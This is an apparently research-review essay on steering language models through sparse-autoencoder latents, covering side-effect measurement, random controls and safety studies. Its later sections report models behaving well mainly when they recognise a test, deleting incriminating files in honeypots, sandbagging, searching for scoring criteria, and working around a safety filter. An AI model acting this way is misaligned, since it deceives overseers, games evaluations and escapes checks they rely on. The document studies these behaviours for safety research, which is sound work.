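The two researchers tested the self-disclaimer latent together with one labelled for philosophy of mind and one for wonder and the cosmos. They used three introspective questions and three practical requests: a tomato soup recipe, an explanation of a car engine and instructions for changing a tyre. Suppressing any one latent at −500 left the practical answers intact. When they suppressed all three at −500, the model often kept the layout of a recipe but filled it with invented codes such as "Vc. 100+", and its explanation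 of the engine kept repeating "high-pressure".

Some of the difference is due to size. The cosine similarities between the three directions are −0.02, 0.24 and 0.11, so their sum has a length of

$$\sqrt{3 + 2(-0.02 + 0.24 + 0.11)} \approx 1.91$$

Suppressing all three latents at −500 therefore moves the activation by about 956, nearly twice as far as suppressing one. It is fairer to compare this with suppressing one latent, or a random direction, at −1,000. The researchers also tried five other sets of three latents that were active on practical answers and had directions with almost the same combined length.

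| Change to Qwen's activations | Outputs with invented codes | Outputs flagged as broken | Relative lexical diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| The three latents at −500 | 7 of 72 | 4% | 0.56 |
| The philosophy latent at −1,000 | 1 of 90 | 4% | 0.65 |
| 50 random directions at −1,000 | 6 of 2,400 | 9% | 0.65 |
| Five other sets of three latents at −500 | 0 of 360 | 8–54% | 0.30–1.17 |

The gap between 7 of 72 and 6 of 2,400 is unlikely to be due to chance, and it probably understates the real difference. The researchers read the six random cases and found three ordinary uses of brackets, such as "fiscal year (FY)", two repetitive loops and one borderline code. All seven cases from the 72 were genuine.

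However, the first column counts only the kind of damage that this set of latents produced, and the detector matches patterns as specific as "Vc." followed by a number. The other columns don't show that the three latents did more damage overall than random directions, and some of the other sets did considerably more. So the experiment shows that, on Qwen, these latents together cause an unusual failure that testing them one at a time would not have predicted.

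Results from the other models are better evidence of how much damage steering does. On Gemma, turning up three latents together broke 21 of 36 practical answers, while random directions of the same size broke 2 of 120. Turning the three down by the same amount broke hardly any. On Llama 3.1 8B, suppressing three latents together broke 5 of 24 practical answers, while matched random directions broke none of 120. But pushing one latent equally far broke 3 of 24, so the size of the push may explain the difference between one latent and three in that test.

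Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen conclude that each of the three Qwen latents can substitute for the others, but that the model needs at least some of them to fill its sentences with sensible content. Their experiment doesn't establish this, because the steering was far stronger than the latents' normal contribution. The philosophy latent was on average only about 12 units more active on introspective answers than on practical ones. If its decoder direction has a length of about 1, subtracting 500 takes away far more than the latent contributes, even at tokens where the latent is inactive. Ablating the three latents would be a better test of whether the model needs them. The latents also don't fully substitute for each other, since suppressing any two of the three at −500 broke the explanation of the engine.

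The study is a preprint on three models with at most 8 billion parameters each. Most of its comparisons use the same six prompts, and four of the seven outputs with invented codes came from the recipe prompt. The SAEs for Qwen and Gemma were trained on the models' base versions, so they were a slight mismatch for the instruction-tuned versions in the study.

### Damage that common checks miss

The figures for broken outputs come from a simple detector that flags text if it is shorter than 20 characters, repeats a word at least six times in a row or repeats a character at least 21 times in a row. Papers on steering often use such checks to confirm that a model is still writing properly.

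No word occurs twice in a row in "I ponder on the nature of thought. I ponder on the nature of self," so the detector would not flag even a whole page of similar text. But only 8 of the 14 words in this example are distinct, a diversity of 0.57, and diversity would keep falling if the repetition continued.

When Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen turned up the three Qwen latents together at +500, philosophical words appeared in 32 of 36 practical answers, and the loop detector flagged none of the answers. But every answer was heavily repetitive, and lexical diversity was 35% of normal. Someone who only counted philosophical words and checked for loops would judge the steering effective and harmless.

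Another common check for broken text measures how surprising the steered text is to the unsteered model. This check can miss repetitive text, which is easy to predict, and reject coherent text in an unexpected voice. The answers in Qwen's contemplative voice were 6.8 times as surprising as normal text, while the endless repetition from the latent that the screen wrongly flagged was only 1.3 times as surprising. The check did catch the invented codes, which were 4.4 times as surprising as normal text.

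Lexical diversity can also miss problems. In one of the five other sets of latents, the outputs were more varied than normal, but the detector flagged 54% of them. Using several checks and reading a sample of the outputs seems safest. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen acknowledge that they had no human ratings to calibrate their measures.

Steering can have strong effects without this damage. Turning up a single Llama latent put its typical vocabulary into 50–80% of answers to the practical requests, and lexical diversity was slightly above normal.

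### What a matched random control adds

Any large enough push will change what a model writes. In a space with *n* dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine similarity of about ±1/√*n* with any given direction. Gemma-2-2B's activations have 2,304 dimensions, and √2,304 is 48, so the random pushes of 345 units in the Gemma test added or subtracted about 7 units along a typical feature's direction. Random steering therefore slightly changes a great many features. On Qwen, it reduced the text's lexical diversity by a third and often changed the subject of the answers, although most of the soup recipes remained recognisable.

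If we compare steered text only with unsteered text, we therefore attribute to the latent effects that any push of that size would have. A matched random control measures those effects separately. The random push should change the activation's length and angle by the same amount as the latent does. For example, if the activation has a length of 840, about the average on the tokens that Qwen generates, adding a perpendicular push of length 1,000 produces an activation that is 1.55 times as long as the original and has a cosine similarity of 0.64 with it, whichever perpendicular direction we choose.

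Random directions are still a lenient control. Later layers are probably more sensitive to directions in which activations normally vary, so almost any latent might have a larger effect than random noise. Other latents with similar activity make a stricter comparison. On Qwen, the random directions showed that the size of the push alone didn't cause the invented codes, and the five other sets showed that suppressing just any three active latents didn't either.

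Anthropic reported no random control in its study of bias, so we can't tell how much of the 13% rise in age bias any push of the same size would have caused. A pure effect of size would suggest that all 29 latents move the scores in the same direction, and they did not. An effect can also beat a random control and still not be the intended one, as the experiment on refusals and hallucination in Qwen3.6-27B showed.

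### Why one direction disturbs other features

Let φⱼ(**x**) be the activation of latent *j* in an SAE at a later layer, as a function of the activation **x** that we steer. If we add α**d**ᵢ and α is small, latent *j* changes by approximately

$$\Delta_j \approx \alpha\,\nabla\varphi_j(\mathbf{x}) \cdot \mathbf{d}_i$$

The gradient ∇φⱼ(**x**) points in the direction that raises latent *j* fastest. Steering along **d**ᵢ leaves latent *j* unchanged only if **d**ᵢ is perpendicular to this gradient, and with thousands of latents in a few thousand dimensions, they can't all be perpendicular.

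As steering gets stronger, its effects spread from related features to unrelated ones. Suppose the gradients have length 1 and we count a latent as disturbed if it changes by more than 0.05. A related latent might have a cosine similarity of 0.3 with **d**ᵢ, and an unrelated one 0.02. At α = 1, they change by 0.3 and 0.02, so only the related latent is disturbed. At α = 10, the unrelated latent changes by 0.2, so it is disturbed too.

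The gradient also depends on **x**, so the same push can disturb different latents in different texts. The formula is inaccurate for large pushes. For example, it predicts no change in an inactive latent, because the gradient is zero, but a strong enough push can activate that latent.

### Predicting side effects before steering

Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, tried to predict from a latent's properties how cleanly it would steer. The study used public SAEs and tested 300 latents in each of four models: GPT-2, Pythia-70M, Gemma-2-2B and Llama 3.1 8B. For each latent, Duan added the decoder direction with strength α = 1 at the last token of a mix of texts, including some that activated the latent strongly and some that activated it weakly or not at all.

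Stability, like the score *C* described earlier, measures whether a latent has the same effect on different texts, but it compares each change with the average one. If **Δ**ₖ is the change in the model's raw scores for the next token on text *k*, and **Δ̄** is the average change over *n* texts, then

$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \lvert\cos(\mathbf{\Delta}_k, \bar{\mathbf{\Delta}})\rvert$$

Because of the absolute value, exactly opposite changes also count as consistent, so Duan computed a signed version as well.

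Collateral spread measures how widely steering a latent affects other latents. Duan took a fixed panel of frequently active latents at a later layer, counted how many changed by more than 0.05 on an average text, and divided this count by the average size of the change in the raw scores. The division addresses the objection to Anthropic's accuracy results, because a latent no longer appears to have few side effects just because its overall effect is small.

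Duan then trained a simple model to predict both measures from the SAE's weights and from activations recorded without steering. Duan used the model to rank latents left out of its training, then steered on new texts with 25 to 32 of the latents predicted to be cleanest and as many of those predicted to be messiest. The table lists the clean group first in each pair and marks statistically significant differences with an asterisk.

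| Setting | Strongest single predictor | Stability | Collateral per effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Crowding, for collateral count (0.47) | 0.61, 0.54* | 3.49, 4.01* |
| Pythia-70M | Direct effect on output, for collateral count (0.39) | 0.88, 0.80* | 0.68, 0.71 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Encoder length, for signed stability (0.35) | 0.17, 0.21 | 0.43, 0.45* |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Direct effect on output, for collateral count (0.46) | 0.22, 0.21 | 0.21, 0.28* |

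Crowding is the average similarity between a latent's decoder direction and its nearest neighbours. The direct effect on output is how much the decoder direction would change the raw scores if no later layer processed it. The numbers in brackets are rank correlations.

Screening helped somewhat in every setting, but only GPT-2 improved on both measures, and its collateral result was not significant under the strictest correction for multiple tests. The gain was most useful in Llama, where the latents predicted to be clean had about a quarter less collateral for the same effect. In Gemma the reduction was only 4%.

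The best predictor probably differs between models because their SAEs differ. Directions are much more crowded in the SAEs for GPT-2 and Pythia, with average similarities of 0.39 and 0.37, than in Gemma's, at 0.18. In three of the SAEs, all decoder directions have the same length, so length can't predict anything. In Llama's SAE the lengths vary, and length was the best predictor of signed stability. Duan treats these differences only as context, because the causes can't be separated with four settings and a different SAE for each model. When Duan replaced Llama's SAEs with ones four times as wide, prediction still worked but screening became less reliable.

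The low stability scores for Gemma and Llama may matter more to users than the differences between groups. Even the latents expected to be cleanest scored only about 0.2, so their effects on different texts had little in common. Like *C*, the stability score may understate the consistency that someone steering towards a topic would notice. Still, the low scores are a reason not to assume that an effect seen on one prompt will appear on the next.

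Duan's steering was also very weak. In GPT-2, Pythia and Gemma, the KL divergence between the original and steered predictions, which is zero if they are identical, averaged 0.007 or less. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen used a strength of −200 to change Gemma's voice, though at a different layer. Duan tested other strengths only in GPT-2, where the latents predicted to be clean no longer had a significant advantage in side effects at α = 2. The predictions may therefore not apply to steering strong enough to notice.

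### Latents that are cheap to steer

Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Steer*, used similar geometric measures to predict the steering strength each latent needs to produce a fixed effect. They selected latents that were more active on unsafe requests than on neutral text. For each latent, they looked for the smallest of eight strengths that raised the model's refusal rate by at least 10 percentage points.

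Latents in crowded neighbourhoods tended to need less steering strength. The rank correlation between crowding and required strength was −0.55 at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, where the relation was clearest, and about −0.2 in Llama 3.1 8B. In Qwen3-8B, crowding didn't predict the required strength among the latents that reached the target.

Khan and colleagues attribute this to overlap between decoder directions. If two directions have a cosine similarity of *c*, adding α of one also adds about α*c* along the other. When neighbouring latents promote the same behaviour, this overlap makes the target behaviour easier to produce. Consistent with this, the neighbours of easily steered latents were on average 3.4 times as closely aligned with refusal as the neighbours of the other latents.

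The same overlap should make side effects worse when the neighbours represent something else. In Duan's GPT-2 results, steering more crowded latents disturbed more latents at a later layer. But a crowded latent needs less strength, which reduces side effects. If it reaches the target at α = 2 and has a similarity of 0.4 with its neighbours, steering it adds about 0.8 along each of them. Steering an isolated latent that needs α = 5 adds 0.5 if the similarity is 0.1 and 1.0 if it is 0.2, so its side effects could be smaller or larger than the crowded latent's. Khan and colleagues left side effects to future work, and nobody seems to have compared the two kinds of latent when both are steered to the same target effect.

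Their measurements also have limits. They tested only one behaviour and only positive steering. Their keyword search found 57.5% of the refusals that an independent judge identified. Their filter for broken text looks for very short outputs, single repeated tokens and surprising text, so it could miss recycled phrases, like the detector described earlier.

### What an intervention leaves untouched

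Steering can also fail to change enough. Suppose later layers read a concept along a direction **u**. If we ablate a set *A* of latents and restore the error term, the amount of the concept that remains is

$$\mathbf{u}\cdot\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{u}\cdot\mathbf{b}^{dec} + \sum_{i \notin A} z_i\,(\mathbf{u}\cdot\mathbf{d}_i) + \mathbf{u}\cdot\mathbf{e}$$

Ablating every latent in the SAE would still leave what the decoder bias and the reconstruction error contribute to the activation. Suppose the activation contains 6 units of a concept, with 3 from the latents labelled for it, 1 from other latents and 2 from the reconstruction error. Ablating all the labelled latents would remove only half of the concept.

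Duan cites work by Engels, Riggs and Tegmark, who could predict a substantial part of the reconstruction error from the original activation, so the error is not just random noise. This doesn't prove that the error contains any particular concept, but a user can check by training a probe for the concept and measuring how much of the probe's direction remains after the ablation. Reconstruction error is less of an obstacle to amplification, which only has to add enough of the concept.

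Other latents can also sustain a behaviour when one is suppressed. Suppressing a single latent did no harm, which Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen attribute to compensation by the latents they left alone. Those latents may already have supplied enough, as in the earlier example of a concept divided among three latents, or later layers may have compensated for the change. Distinguishing the two would require measuring whether other components become more active after the suppression.

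The concept may also reach the output from other tokens. If we change only the last token, as Duan did, later layers can still get the concept from earlier tokens. Steering at every token prevents this, but it also changes how the model processes the user's question, and Anthropic listed that effect among the weaknesses of its method.

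## Interventions on safety-related features

In several safety studies, a team chose a latent because it seemed to represent something dangerous or protective, changed it, and drew conclusions about the model from the result. How reliable these conclusions are depends largely on how the team chose the latent and what it compared the result with.

### Refusing unsafe requests

In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, a team from EleutherAI and Microsoft chose a latent by its effect on the model's behavior, so a wrong label couldn't have misled them. They first found fewer than 100 candidates by recording which latents fired while Phi-3 Mini refused to write a manual for making a Molotov cocktail. They then clamped candidates to a value of 12 while the model answered 250 prompts from Wild Guard, a benchmark of safe and unsafe requests that are often worded to look like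 the other kind. Latent 22373 raised refusals most consistently. The table compares it with a system prompt (an instruction at the start of the conversation) that told the model to consider safety.

| | Unsteered | System prompt | Latent at 10 | Latent at 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe Wild Guard requests refused | 58% | 70% | 91% | 96% |
| Safe Wild Guard requests refused | 6% | 18% | 41% | 68% |
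| Multi-turn attacks that succeeded | 56% | 29% | 43% | 33% |
| Accuracy on MMLU | 69% | 68% | 59% | 36% |
| Accuracy on GSM8K (school mathematics) | 83% | 84% | 70% | 36% |

At a steering strength of 10, Phi-3 Mini refused 32 percentage points more of the unsafe requests and 35 points more of the safe ones. The gap between the two refusal rates was 52 points without steering, 50 at a strength of 10 and 28 at 12. Steering therefore made the model more likely to refuse but no better at distinguishing unsafe requests from safe ones. The system prompt kept the gap at 51 points, hardly changed the test scores and stopped more of the attacks in which a user leads the model step by step to a harmful answer. It did worse on a second benchmark, XSTest, where the model refused 55% of safe requests with the prompt and 36% with steering at a strength of 10.

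The team got a better result with Llama 3.1 8B. Clamping a refusal latent to 2.5 raised refusals of unsafe Wild Guard requests from 60% to 80% and refusals of safe ones from 3% to 12%, so the gap between the two rates widened from 57 to 68 points. But accuracy on GSM8K fell from 79% to 61%.

Clamping may have reduced accuracy by damaging the model generally. This is a simpler explanation than the one the paper's abstract suggests, that refusal latents also carry information the model needs for other tasks. In the team's own comparison, clamping a latent for Western philosophy found in the same Molotov refusal could lower test scores even further, and the model claimed that Alan Turing had created the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles. The steered model's tendency to answer C on MMLU also looks like general damage. The main comparisons lack a matched random control, which could have tested this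 explanation.

The sixth premise, that steering has no side effects at the strength people use, is the most doubtful here. In early trials by the EleutherAI and Microsoft team, the text mostly began to change only when the team clamped latents above 10. By 12, Phi-3 Mini's MMLU score was not far above the 25% expected from guessing. Khan and colleagues didn't measure side effects in their search for the smallest effective strength, so we don't know whether weaker steering would avoid this loss. The EleutherAI and Microsoft team suggests steering only when a separate classifier is unsure about a request. This would leave most safe requests unaffected, but the classifier would then be what separates most safe requests from unsafe ones.

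Korznikov and colleagues reported in 2025 that steering along harmless-looking latents can weaken a model's refusals, so it is worth measuring refusals even when steering for an unrelated purpose.

### Suppressing a model's sense that a scenario is fake

Developers often test a model in honeypots, invented scenarios that tempt it to misbehave. In one Anthropic honeypot, the model works for a company and can delete files that would expose its own misconduct. If a model behaves well only because it recognises the test, its behaviour is poor evidence of how it will behave in real use.

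Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which reports the company's pre-release tests, describes an attempt to measure this. The team compared an early and a late snapshot of the model and looked for latents that had become more active on such scenarios. Four seemed relevant, labelled "fake or suspicious content", "fictional content and entities", "machine-generated text" and "rationalism and AI safety". The team found six more by less systematic methods, including "living in a simulation or dream". It also made four steering vectors from pairs of contrasting prompts, such as a sentence introducing a fictional scenario and a sentence introducing a real one.

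None of the ten labels describes a model recognising an evaluation. The argument therefore needs an extra step, from "the model represents this text as fake" to "the model recognises that someone is testing it".

The researchers steered against each direction at every token. They tuned the strength by hand to get a large effect without garbling the text, and left out answers that a classifier marked as garbled. The table shows how often the model took a misaligned action, such as deleting the files.

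| Scenarios | Unsteered answers that mention a test | Misaligned actions, unsteered | Misaligned actions, steered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 honeypot prompts | over 80% | 0% | 0% to 8–9%, depending on the direction |
| 50 research sabotage prompts | 100% | 0% | up to a few per cent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

On the honeypot prompts, every direction reduced mentions of a test. Ten random latents, applied at the same size, reduced them less and produced no misaligned actions. If the team tested each random latent on all 100 prompts, these controls produced no misaligned actions in about 1,000 answers, so chance is very unlikely to explain eight in 100 but could easily explain one. Even if a direction had no special effect, a single misaligned action would fall among its 100 answers rather than the controls' 1,000 about 9% of the time, and the team tried 14 directions. The increase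 on research sabotage, one or a few answers out of 50, is similarly weak evidence.

The team could also have used other active latents as a stricter control. Latents for document formatting and for colons in data files would have been suitable, since they had become more active on the same scenarios and appeared in the ranking that produced the first four latents.

Suppressing the latent labeled "fake or suspicious content" had some of the broadest effects in a separate set of longer, multi-turn tests. The latent promotes words such as "fraud" and "suspicious", and many honeypots involve fraud, so suppressing it might make the model less alert to wrongdoing rather than less aware of a test. Anthropic thinks this unlikely, because neither its prompts nor the texts that activate the latents seem to concern ethics. The vector contrasting fictional with real scenarios supports Anthropic's view,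 since it had similarly broad effects and neither of its two prompts concerns fraud. In one transcript, the steered model also used data marked "do not use" and wrote that it was breaking the rules, so it still recognized the wrongdoing.

Steering may also change behavior by impairing the model in general. In one honeypot, the unsteered model refused to delete the incriminating files without mentioning a test. With one of the contrast vectors suppressed, it carried out its routine tasks and then deleted the files without reasoning about whether it should. Anthropic takes this as a hint that unspoken awareness of being tested had contributed to the refusal, but acknowledges that steering may simply have made the model reason less well.

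The fifth premise is also open to question, because changing a latent's activity shows what the latent can do, not what it normally does. To check this, the team sampled ten answers to each honeypot prompt from the earlier snapshot and tested whether the activity of the four latents predicted which answers were misaligned. Among answers that didn't mention a test, it predicted misalignment only weakly, so the latents' ordinary variation explains little of the model's behaviour, even though changing them can affect it.

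Anthropic concludes that Sonnet 4.5's good behaviour depends partly on recognising tests. This conclusion seems fair if "recognising tests" includes a vaguer sense that a scenario is unreal. Anthropic also notes that the steered model never misbehaved more often than the older Claude Sonnet 4, which took misaligned actions on about 11% of the honeypot prompts and over 40% of the research sabotage prompts.

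### Contrasting prompts instead of latents

For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic repeated the experiment without suppressing any SAE latents. The model's *System Card* (2026) describes four vectors made from contrasting prompts, two of which used prompts from Hua and colleagues. The controls were vectors made the same way from sentences unrelated to safety, such as one about a train arriving and one about a train leaving. These controls are a closer match than a random direction because they share the method and the sentence structure.

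Misaligned behaviour clearly increased only when the team suppressed the vector that contrasts testing with ordinary conversation, mostly because the model cooperated more with misuse and harmful system prompts. The other vectors and the controls had much smaller effects. Misaligned actions stayed near zero in the scenarios about blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime, whichever vector the team suppressed.

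The team also checked whether the model had stopped recognising the test or had only stopped mentioning it. They used an activation oracle, a model trained to describe another model's activations in words, on 50 randomly chosen tokens of each answer in the blackmail scenario. Steering almost eliminated explicit mentions of a test, but the oracle still often found signs that the model was aware of one. A drop in mentions is therefore weak evidence that the model no longer recognises the test.

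The remaining awareness may be lower than it looks, because Anthropic counted an answer as aware if any of the 50 descriptions mentioned an evaluation. If the oracle wrongly mentioned one for 2% of tokens, and these errors were independent, this rule would count 64% of unaware answers as aware.

Anthropic offers two possible explanations for the increase in cooperation with misuse. Opus 4.6 may be more willing to help with misuse in real use than in tests. Or wondering whether it is being tested may be part of how the model recognises misuse, in which case it would also wonder this with real users. Zvi Mowshowitz comments in *Claude Opus 4.6* that the second explanation should not be hard to test. One way would be to check whether the model's doubts are also active on real misuse requests.

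Later models show a similar pattern. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of the results for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that suppressing contrast vectors again increased cooperation with misuse and harmful system prompts but had limited effects on deception and power-seeking. The steered model still misbehaved less than unsteered Opus 4.6. In the card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports that the model mentions tests significantly more often than earlier models and that tests can largely be distinguished from real use by its internal activity, but that the effects on behaviour seen so far are only modest.

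Anthropic steered with some SAE latents in early versions of Mythos Preview to study why the model sometimes took destructive actions that users hadn't authorised. Latents for unsafe or rule-breaking actions were often active at these moments. Changing these latents made the destructive action more likely in some contexts and less likely in others, apparently by drawing attention to the transgression and prompting caution or refusal in the latter cases. Suppressing a "rule-breaking" latent to make the model safer could therefore have the opposite effect.

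### A latent for misrepresenting ability

Sandbagging means deliberately doing badly on a test, for example to hide a dangerous ability. *Can SAE steering reveal sandbagging?* tests a latent labeled "Intentional misrepresentation of true capability or value for strategic advantage", which describes sandbagging almost perfectly. If the label also described the latent's effect, suppressing the latent should make the model show its full ability.

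The researchers behind *Can SAE steering reveal sandbagging?* gave Llama 3.3 70B 1,000 multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and computer security. It scored 58.6% normally and 15.6% when the prompt told it to answer wrongly. They then steered it with 15 latents, five of them related to sandbagging, deception or testing, five to expertise or accuracy, and five to unrelated subjects. They measured how much of the lost accuracy came back:

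$$\text{recovery} = \frac{a_{steered} - a_{sandbagging}}{a_{true} - a_{sandbagging}}$$

The last column of the table converts the recovery rates back into accuracy.

| Change | Recovery | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| "Intentional misrepresentation" latent at −1 | 24.7% | 26.2% |
| "Random selection probability word problems" latent at −1 | 26.3% | 26.9% |
| "Japanese emoticons" latent at +0.5 | 21.8% | 25.0% |
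| Telling the model that it is not in an evaluation | 83.3% | 51.4% |

The best latent was one of the unrelated ones. The questions have four options, so random guessing would score 25%, which equals a recovery of about 22%. With 1,000 questions, the standard error of the score is about 1.4 points, and none of the three latents is clearly above guessing. They may have only disrupted the instruction to answer wrongly, so the results don't show that steering recovered any hidden knowledge.

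The researchers acknowledge that steering may have acted as noise and that a model instructed to fail is unlikely to resemble one that sandbags without being told to. They still judge the sandbagging-related latents slightly better overall than the unrelated ones, which is hard to establish with five hand-picked latents in each group. The label may well be accurate for the texts that activate the latent, such as stories about people who hide their strengths, but the experiment casts doubt on the fifth premise, that the latent has a matching effect on the model's own behaviour.

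### Suppressing private data

It is also unclear whether attempts to stop models from leaking private data have a specific effect or disrupt the model generally. Researchers usually count an attempt as successful if the model assigns a lower probability to the private text. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Logprob Without Causal Verification*, tested whether a lower probability is enough to show success.

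Researchers trained three open models on artificial clinical notes that ended with a patient's name, ID, phone number and email address. They used an SAE at each of three layers in each model, which gave 36 combinations of model, layer and type of private data. For each combination, they tested latents that were strongly active near the private data and, without relying on labels, chose the latent that lowered the data's log-probability most when they steered against it. The intervention subtracted twice the latent's contribution, which reversed the contribution's sign, whereas ablation would only have removed it.

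A fall in log-probability can leave the leak in place. Suppose the model gives the next digit of a phone number a probability of 0.9 and steering reduces it to 0.6. The log-probability falls by 0.41, which beats the team's threshold of 0.3, but the digit is still the most likely one and the model will usually write it. The researchers therefore also measured each token's rank among the model's predictions and added up

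$$b = \sum_t \log_2(\text{rank}_t)$$

A token ranked first adds 0 and one ranked eighth adds 3, so *b* rises only if other tokens move above the private ones. The control changes were the same size and at the same tokens, but in random directions.

Seventeen of the 36 interventions succeeded when judged by log-probability alone. Only one passed when the team also required *b* to rise by at least 1 and both effects to be at least five times as large as the control's. Only three passed with a factor of two, so the result doesn't depend much on the exact factor.

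The only success was for names at layer 16 of Llama 3.1 8B, where the latent's effect on log-probability was almost 2,000 times the control's. The effect persisted with Korean prompts and other unfamiliar formats. None of 20 other decoder directions from the same SAE had a comparable effect, and accuracy on three general tests changed by at most one point. This is good evidence that a latent can suppress one kind of private data without much other damage.

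At layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, by contrast, random directions lowered the probability more than the chosen latent did. For names, all 20 other decoder directions also did. The drop there seems to come from disturbing the activations rather than from removing the name. Accuracy on general tests fell by 12–34 points in the two failed cases the team checked.

A second experiment by Lee and colleagues is less informative than it appears. They chose latents by how often each was active just before the private data, and found that ablating 146 of 150 was indistinguishable from a random change of equal size. But they compared the effect that remained after each change, and counted any ratio between 0.5 and 2 as indistinguishable. Suppose the private text in the context raises the log-probability by 2.5. If a random change leaves all of this and ablating a latent leaves 2.0, the ratio is 0.8, so a latent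 that carried a fifth of the effect would count as no better than random.

### The toxic persona

OpenAI's work on emergent misalignment is the most encouraging case. Emergent misalignment occurs when training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, also makes it malicious on unrelated subjects. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) compared how active GPT-4o's latents were before and after such training. Several latents that had become more active seemed to represent misaligned characters. The one with the strongest effect, called the "toxic persona" latent, is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters.

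Turning this latent up in the original model produced malicious answers, and turning it down in a misaligned model reduced them. Damage to the model is an unlikely explanation for both results, because a large random change might make malicious answers rarer by garbling them but is unlikely to make a well-behaved model coherently malicious. The latent's activity also helped predict which models had become misaligned. The team interpreted the latent only after finding a change in its activity, so the search didn't have to rely on its label. Andy Arditi and Runjin Chen later reported similar latents in smaller open-weight models, so the finding is less likely to depend on one model or one SAE.

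A latent for toxic characters may also help the model write villains, so suppressing it permanently could affect more than misalignment. OpenAI also found several persona latents, so if one is removed, the others may sustain some of the misaligned behaviour. Further training on a few hundred harmless examples was a simpler repair, and it restored good behaviour. The latent may therefore be more useful for diagnosing misalignment than for correcting it.

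### Latents as leads and as controls

Anthropic used latents for diagnosis while training Mythos Preview. The team used contrasting texts to identify latents for concepts such as deception, distress and reward hacking (getting a high score by exploiting the scoring). It then regularly sampled transcripts and flagged any in which a latent's highest activation was in the top 1% of a reference set. Claude sorted the flagged transcripts into groups, and the team dropped groups in which the model was only reading about the concept or writing fiction. People then read the most worrying of the remaining transcripts.

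A flag means little by itself. If ordinary transcripts resemble the reference set, each latent flags one in 100 of them whatever it represents, and 50 independent latents would flag about 40% of all transcripts. The later steps make the method useful. In one flagged transcript, the model searched the file system for its scoring criteria and found them, and a "strategic manipulation" latent fired during the search. In another, a latent for guilt over wrongdoing fired when the model emptied files it had no tool to delete. The tool was missing because of a bug in the training task, which the flag helped uncover.

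A latent's label may not describe what the model "thinks", even when the latent points to a transcript worth reading. When a safety filter blocked a dangerous setting, Mythos Preview looked for a way around it, and latents for evasion, secrecy and policy violations fired. But a tool that describes activations in words suggested that the model regarded its workaround as legitimate. Anthropic concludes that the latents tracked getting around a check, not a belief that doing so was wrong.

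In Anthropic's June 2026 *Circuits Updates*, a collection of preliminary results, Kevin Der and colleagues describe two practical problems with such investigations. An SAE produces a separate set of active latents for every token, so even a short transcript can have thousands, sometimes millions, of activations to interpret. For example, a 1,000-token answer with 100 active latents per token has 100,000 activations. Many of the latents are also irrelevant to safety because they concern syntax or word choice.

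To remedy this, they propose averaging the activations over a whole conversation turn and training an SAE on the averages, which would leave 100 active latents for the same answer. In one example, an open model wrongly gave 95 as the highest number below 100 without a 9. The ordinary SAE's most active latents concerned arithmetic and digits, while the most active latent in the SAE trained on averages concerned incorrect answers to number puzzles.

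Across many turns, Claude Sonnet 4.6 preferred the averaged latents to the ordinary ones as a complete description 77% of the time. But it picked the right turn out of ten only 74% of the time from the averaged latents, compared with 95% from the ordinary ones, which often contain specific words from the text. Averaging also hides where in the answer something happened. It makes the list of latents shorter and more relevant, but doesn't show that a latent has the effect its label suggests.

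A wrong label may not matter when a latent is only used to flag transcripts for review, because a reviewer can read the transcript, discard it, and lose only some time. If a developer clamps a latent in a product, an error affects every conversation, including those that nobody reads. The stakes in the evaluation awareness experiments are between these two. No users talked to the steered models, but a wrong interpretation could still give a developer too much or too little confidence in its safety tests, so the controls matter.

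Using latents to find transcripts for review still depends on the third premise, that a latent activates whenever its concept is present. To estimate how much misconduct goes unflagged, reviewers would also have to read a random sample of the transcripts that no latent flagged.
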